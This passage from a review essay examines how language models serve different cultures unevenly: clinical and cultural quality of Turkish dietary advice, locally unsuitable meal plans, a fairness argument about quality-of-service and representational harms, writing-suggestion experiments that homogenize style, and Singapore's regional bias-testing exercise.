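The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covered 81–92% of the checklist, and none showed a significant difference between the languages. Their Turkish advice scored 4.9 to 5.0 for cultural appropriateness. Cosmos-8B and Trendyol-LLM-7B, two small models adapted to Turkish, received the lowest cultural ratings.

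Although coverage was equal, clinical hazards were more common in Turkish for all nine models. These included recommending a food the patient must not eat and giving potassium advice that ignored a blood pressure drug. The hazard rate was almost twice as high in Turkish for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference was significant only for Llama 3.3 70B after correction for the number of comparisons. The consistent direction across models makes chance a less likely explanation, though this evidence is weaker because all the models advised the same 76 patients. The graders also disagreed about safety more often than about the checklist. They were unanimous on whether a response contained anything critically unsafe for only 45% of responses.

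The results were probably better than in CCBENCH-Health partly because the prompt named the country, and the cases of fasting patients mentioned the fast. Göz and colleagues did not test a prompt without the country, so they can't say how much naming it helped. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.2 followed few norms in CCBENCH-Health even when it was given a list of them.

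The two tests also use different criteria. A meal plan has to name foods, so a model that knows the patient lives in Türkiye can easily include lentil soup and measure it in ladles. The graders checked for such foods and measures, but not whether the plan suited the patient's own habits or budget. In CCBENCH-Health, an answer had to suit a particular person who might, for example, want relatives to help make a decision. A model that does very well on the meal plans could therefore still do badly on CCBENCH-Health.

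The two studies also differ in the models and cultures they tested. They have no models in common, and the proprietary models in the Turkish study are mostly newer. Türkiye is probably better documented than some of the communities in CCBENCH-Health, where models did worst on the Afghan personas. Grading may explain some of the remaining difference in results, since agreement with human graders was 90% in one study and under two-thirds in the other.

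The Turkish results for fasting patients are encouraging but limited. Only 12 of the 76 cases involved Ramadan, and the high ratings came from a panel of language models judging other language models' advice. Göz and colleagues report that the dietitian's ratings closely matched the panel's on the other four cultural criteria, but they don't report a comparison for Ramadan.

### Local foods in nutrition advice

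A meal plan can be medically sound and still be hard to follow. Kairat, Adilmetova and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Personalized Stage-Specific Dietary Recommendations*, asked ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Copilot for meal plans for people with kidney disease. The plans included quinoa and tofu, which were not part of the usual local diet; brown rice, which local people rarely bought; and almond milk, which was expensive and hard to find. Such suggestions are inconvenient, and they become a medical problem if patients replace the missing food with something their kidneys can't handle. The researchers did not follow patients to see whether this happened.

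Asking for a particular cuisine can introduce other mistakes. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* (2026) compared plans for dialysis patients who wanted a particular cuisine, such as Thai or French, with plans for patients who had no preference. Reviewers found an average of one error per response for the first group and 0.48 for the second. The most common error was naming a dish, such as Spanish flan, without listing its ingredients. Dialysis patients have to limit potassium and phosphorus, so they need to know what a dish contains. French cooking is well known, though, so the chatbots may have left out ingredients they could have listed.

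Not knowing a dish's ingredients is more dangerous when someone can't safely eat one of them. Bulgur and simit, a sesame-covered bread ring, are ordinary foods in Türkiye, and both contain gluten, which people with coeliac disease must avoid. Göz and colleagues put such foods on their checklists as things a plan must not include. The nine models' responses averaged 94% on the checklists' prohibitions. That figure covers every kind of forbidden advice, so it doesn't show how well the models can identify which Turkish foods contain gluten.

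Even less evidence exists for foods that are missing from public nutrition tables. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) tested how well seven downloadable models estimated the calories in portions of different sizes. The estimates changed too little with portion weight, especially for vegetables and mixed dishes. All the foods came from an American database and all the prompts were in English. The researchers warn that their method for improving the estimates may work less well for foods that no public table lists, because the models may have learned the American values in training. Both problems could affect someone counting calories in a home-cooked stew from Kano or Kathmandu, since it is a mixed dish and may have no published figures.

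## Everyday knowledge and fairness

Language models answer questions about daily life better for some countries than for others, but a difference in quality isn't unfair in itself. A guidebook to Rome is no use in Lagos, but its publisher hasn't treated people there unfairly. Anyone who calls language models unfair has to explain how they differ from the guidebook. The usual answer is that companies offer language models to everyone, for almost any purpose.

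### Poor service, poor portrayal and lost opportunities

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 papers and other documents on the harm that algorithms can do. They use the term quality-of-service harm for cases where a system works worse for some groups of users than for others. The affected users may feel that the system wasn't made for them, put in extra work to get the same result, or lose some of the benefit. For example, in speech recognition research that Shelby and colleagues cite, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and some people changed how they talked so that the software would understand them.

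Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. When GPT-4 kept answering food questions about West Java with the same spicy dish, it gave a narrow picture of the people there. This can affect even those who never use the model, because others may form their opinion of West Java from its answers.

Both kinds of harm differ from allocative harm, in which a system withholds things such as jobs, loans or housing. When a bank's software turns down applicants from one region, they lose money or an opportunity because of a decision about them, whereas nobody has made a decision about a user when a chatbot suggests a dinner whose ingredients they can't buy. But one kind of harm can lead to another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poorer service could result in unequal wages as people use language models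 more at work. For example, someone who gets worse help with a job application may not get the job.

### The argument and the evidence for it

The fairness argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies offer the same product to people everywhere.
2. It serves some groups worse than others.
3. Those groups did not choose this and cannot easily avoid it.
4. The difference matters to their lives.
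5. So it is unfair.

The conclusion also depends on a moral principle, roughly that a provider should not leave some of its users with a serious disadvantage that they did not choose and cannot avoid. No experiment can prove this principle. Many people would accept it for a public service such as the post, but some of the objections below are about whether it applies to a private company.

People in very different places clearly use the same products. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and found that 85% used ChatGPT. Only 27% used a paid version of any tool, so the objection that users pay full price for a worse product would not apply to most of them.

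As earlier sections explained, the evidence that models serve some groups worse is strong for facts about daily life and weaker for manners. Language adds to the difference. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked models open-ended questions based on real conversations and found that answers were worse in low-resource languages. Users who write in English as a second language may also get slightly worse answers. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 downloadable models on about 191,000 prompts that varied in fluency. For each aspect of fluency, one extra point on a four-point scale was associated with response quality 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. The difference in quality between the lowest and highest scores on any one aspect would therefore be less than half a point.

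Users also did not choose the gaps, since they have no say in what text developers train on. They may not be able to avoid the gaps either. They can switch to a local model, but most of the local models that Choi and colleagues tested missed nearly all of their own country's customs in longer requests.

The evidence is weakest on how much the difference matters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The typical user was a student or gig worker who relied on ChatGPT as a tutor, a translator and a first source of health explanations. A mistake could do more harm to them than to someone who can easily ask a teacher or doctor. But the analysis covered what people asked, not whether the answers were accurate or helpful.

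Oyemike and colleagues asked users about their problems with AI tools. About 52% of those whose answers they could classify reported at least one cultural or linguistic problem. That figure includes the 29% who said the tools misunderstood their accent or language. The 21% who complained that the tools lacked cultural awareness are more relevant to everyday knowledge. About 85% of all respondents checked answers against other sources, most often Google, which takes time and mobile data.

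The survey had no comparison group in Europe or North America, where many users also check answers, so these figures don't show that Kenyans and Nigerians have more trouble than other people. The team recruited mainly through social media and professional networks, and 95% of respondents were under 35. Less educated or less experienced users might have more problems, or different ones.

Interview evidence is also mixed. *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025) reports interviews about ChatGPT with people from Iran, Germany and the United States. One American thought that Iranians might get less relevant answers because the training data was mostly Western, while one Iranian hoped that such systems would help people in different cultures understand each other. The American was guessing about other people's experience, so the remark is weak evidence of harm.

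### Writing with suggestions in India and the United States

Experiments can test for harm more directly by comparing people who write with and without a model. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

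Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions as they typed. GPT-4o, then a new model, generated the suggestions, which were at most ten words long. They could press a key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. The other participants wrote without help.

| | Average time without suggestions | Average time with suggestions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% |
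| Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% |

Indians saved slightly more time than Americans, although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more, based on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions a person accepted, for texts with up to seven accepted suggestions. This is not a good measure of how much the tool helped. Indians accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw (25% against 19%), which lowers their result. The measure also includes words that people typed themselves, so a fast typist who accepts two suggestions scores very well.

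The team also reports that Indians changed or deleted accepted suggestions in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The difference could easily be chance, since each figure varied by more than four points when the team recalculated it on random samples of the texts. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that the suggestions served Indians worse in terms of time and effort.

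The evidence that the suggestions changed how people wrote is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues scored the similarity of Indian and American texts on the same topic, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. They also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from. It was right for 91% of the texts written without suggestions and 84% of those written with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed most of what had set Indian and American emails apart.

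The shift may have been partly towards American style and partly towards the model's own. Indians who received suggestions wrote more like Americans who received none, and Americans who received suggestions also wrote more like Indians who received none. The first effect was larger, but both were small. Texts also became more alike within each country, which suggests that some of the change came from stock phrases that the model offered everyone. Indians took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, against 42% for Americans), and this alone could explain why their writing changed more. Agarwal and colleagues consider this heavier use part of the problem, not a flaw in the experiment.

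The content of some texts also changed. One participant, writing without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, whose text included suggestions, mentioned lights and sweets, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". The second description is accurate but could fit many festivals. If this happens to many texts, readers will learn less about what is particular to Diwali, which would be a mild form of representational harm.

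The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored the suggestion of Christmas, which was the favourite festival of three of the 24 who wrote without suggestions and five of the 36 who wrote with them, almost the same share. A smaller share wrote about an Indian public figure with suggestions (44%) than without (54%), but with so few people this difference may be due to chance.

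### Later writing experiments

Two years later, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted this experiment for 149 Indians and Americans, again with GPT-4o, in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. Indians again relied more on the suggestions, which supplied 44% of their text, compared with 18% for Americans. Because every participant received suggestions, the experiment could not test whether suggestions make Indian writing more American.

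The study tested a possible remedy by first showing some participants a chart of the values GPT-4o had expressed in survey answers. These participants took 24% of their text from the suggestions, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. The chart had no clear effect on people who had just answered the same questions about their own values.

A model built for the region may not solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment in India, *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that an Indian model preserved Indian style no better than GPT-4o did, and that telling the model the user was Indian did not help.

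Westerners can also lose their usual writing style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to an imagined boss in their own language. They wrote the first without help and could start each of the others from an AI draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers then counted apologies, polite requests and similar expressions.

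Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer of these expressions per 100 words when they started from the direct draft than when they wrote alone, and Americans used 4.9 more when they started from the apologetic draft. Drafts closer to each group's usual style changed the count by about half an expression or less.

This is largely to be expected, because people barely edited the drafts. On average, 87–95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a draft in an unfamiliar style produced an email in that style. The shift is probably smaller in normal use, because Sakai and colleagues chose the pairs of drafts that differed most. The models that wrote the drafts (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) also used more of the indirect expressions when prompted in Japanese (10.5 per 100 words) than in English (7.8), so a Japanese employee who asks for help in Japanese will tend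 to get something closer to local style than the direct draft in the experiment.

People can also decline the help. Only 64% of the Americans asked for both drafts, compared with 97% of the Japanese, and the main analysis excluded anyone who didn't ask for both. Some of the Americans who asked for no drafts wanted to write in their own words. Nobody sent the emails, so the experiment could not show whether a direct email would have offended a Japanese boss.

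### Objections to the argument

Most companies serve their largest markets first and might argue that they are entitled to. There is a moral case for this, since the same effort helps more people where there are more users. That is a good answer to anyone who demands equally good service for every group immediately, but a less convincing reason not to find out where a product works badly and tell people there, which costs much less than fixing it.

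A market's population also doesn't explain all the gaps. In Choi and colleagues' test of customs hidden in longer requests, models did worst on India and much better on South Korea, although India has about 28 times as many people. But a company may care more about revenue than about the number of users.

Users can state their context, and this sometimes works very well. A user who asks for Celsius will probably get it, but requests about style work less well. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) had five models process 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The models removed 71.5% of the politeness markers, such as "Respected Sir". Explicitly asking the models to preserve cultural expressions reduced the removal of distinctive features by 29%. If that reduction applied equally to politeness markers, the models would still remove about half of them.

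Stating one's context also takes effort that other users don't have to make, which Oh and colleagues call a "cultural prompt engineering tax". *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) collected 238 real prompts from 40 professionals in Indian cities to study, among other things, how people work around the model's cultural limits. A few words may be enough, but sometimes the user has to reveal something private. *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the context that makes answers more relevant often concerns health, money or religion. Users of automatic email suggestions may have nowhere to state their context, and newcomers can't mention a custom they have never heard of.

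A tool that works worse for some people may still be much better for them than no tool. The Indians in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment wrote far faster with suggestions, and Oyemike and colleagues argue that Kenyans and Nigerians use AI tools because they are valuable despite the poor fit. It would be a mistake to withhold a useful model from a country until it worked as well there as in the United States. But people can benefit from something and still get an unfair share. If a city runs half as many buses to one district as to each of the others, that district's residents are better off than with no buses, but they have a reasonable complaint. Their complaint is stronger than a free chatbot user's, because they pay taxes for the buses.

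The comparison with having no tool also leaves out competition. If two people apply for the same job and a model helps one of them more, the other may be worse off than if neither had used it. Saving users time also doesn't help people whom the model portrays badly to others.

Treating people alike, whatever their nationality, makes more sense as giving them an equal chance of a useful answer than as giving them the same answer. Many requests do call for the same treatment everywhere, since a model shouldn't solve an equation less carefully for a user in Kathmandu. But if it gives everyone the same dinner time, it will be right for some and wrong for others. Its default may also reflect particular societies. When models rated behaviour without being told which society to consider, their ratings were close to those they gave for the United States or Australia. Even tests that seem neutral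 can depend on cultural knowledge. Oh and colleagues cite a finding that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of mostly academic subjects, require culturally sensitive knowledge.

A stronger worry is that a model which adapts to a guessed culture will stereotype people. Suppose a woman called Fatima asks for lunch ideas during Ramadan, and the model offers only meals for after sunset. She may be Muslim and not fasting, or not Muslim at all. According to Shelby and colleagues, stereotyping people is a representational harm, and so is classifying them without letting them identify themselves. Sakai and colleagues warn that automatic adaptation can stereotype users, rest on a wrong guess or come across as mimicry. Even a correct guess about the country can lead to a wrong answer, because customs vary so much within countries.

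But a model that never adapts also makes an assumption, though a less visible one. The better course depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A user with a French phone number probably won't mind if the model assumes they use Celsius, and can easily correct it. Religion is more sensitive, so the model can ask a question such as "Will you be fasting while you take this medicine?", which is useful to any patient and assumes nothing about their background. For less sensitive matters, the model can state its assumption, for instance that the dinner is in Madrid, or give answers for two places. The worry about stereotypes is a good reason to be careful about how models adapt, but it doesn't justify leaving gaps in their knowledge.

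### Closing the gap or raising the lowest score

People who agree that the gaps are unfair can still disagree about what to aim for, such as making the scores more equal or raising the lowest score as far as possible. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of everyday questions correctly for users in country A and 60% for users in country B. Its maker considers three changes.

| Change | Country A | Country B | Gap | Lowest score |
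|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 60% |
| Build a better model for everyone | 99% | 68% | 31 points | 68% |
| Add text about country B | 90% | 66% | 24 points | 66% |
| Give users in country A worse answers | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60% |

If the only aim were to close the gap, the maker could do it by giving users in country A worse answers. The scores would then be equal, but nobody would get more correct answers. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that it brings the worse-off group no direct benefit, so only someone who values equality above all else could support it for its own sake. Others would have to point to an indirect benefit, such as complaints from users in country A that led the maker to improve the model everywhere.

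If the aim is to raise the lowest score, the model that is better for everyone is preferable, even though it widens the gap between countries. It is the right choice for someone in country B who wants to know what to bring to a wedding, because a better answer for someone in country A does them no harm. The choice is harder when people compete. If students from both countries use the model to apply for the same scholarship, those in country B may do better with a model that scores 66% for their country and 90% for country A than with one that scores 68% and 99%.

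For most everyday requests, raising the lowest country score is a more sensible aim than narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The gap is still worth measuring because it can show that a better result is possible and that the developer has not achieved it for everyone. But a developer that reported only the gap could claim progress after its best score fell, so it should also publish the score for each country.

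### Regional testing by public bodies

*Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes AI models, says that researchers have no systematic way to measure, or to predict before release, which cultures models are most likely to leave out or distort.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran one of the larger public tests, a red-teaming exercise. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and a regional language. The models, all now old, were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean programme built for Southeast Asia. More than 300 people took part in a second round online.

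The experts first chose the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. Experts from India chose gender, religion and caste, and experts from South Korea chose gender, region and physical appearance. A test designed around American concerns would probably have left out caste. Participants then wrote prompts as ordinary users might, without trying to trick the model, and flagged biased responses. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses from the first round, and 86% of those took only one prompt.

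Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially likely to draw biased answers. Another successful question was which city in China is the richest. That question arguably has a factual answer, so the total depends partly on what the annotators counted as bias.

About 69% of the accepted responses were in regional languages and 31% in English. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) presents this as a finding that the models' safeguards were weaker in regional languages. IMDA is more cautious, because participants' language skills may have affected the result. Participants also submitted only the responses they thought were biased, so the data don't include the number of attempts in each language, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The exercise shows that models stereotype people in Asia, but it had no comparable group of Europeans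 or Americans, so it can't show whether they do so more than elsewhere.

The exercise tested for representational harm, not for gaps in everyday knowledge. A model could avoid every stereotype on the experts' lists and still not know what guests in Hanoi usually bring to dinner. To test for such gaps, a public body would need to collect reference answers from residents, as BLEnD did.

IMDA plans to use the results to build benchmarks for cultural bias in the region and to automate some of the testing, because human testers are expensive. It also reports that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, is looking into a similar exercise with more Indian languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) recommends the method to other governments, partly because small companies could not afford such tests themselves.

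Singapore has also put 70 million Singapore dollars into a programme for models better suited to Southeast Asia. Its National Research Foundation supported *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for the region's languages and cultures. The benchmark showed that models had trouble recognizing risks that depended on local culture.

These plans have not yet produced a regular series of results. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later exercise with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, but that exercise tested whether AI applications leak data, so it can't show whether newer models stereotype people less than the 2024 models did.

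Laboratories have promised less. The developers of the four models cooperated with the 2024 exercise, but the next steps in IMDA's summary are for public bodies and other testers. They include no commitment from the developers to publish results by country. Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 has no multilingual test.
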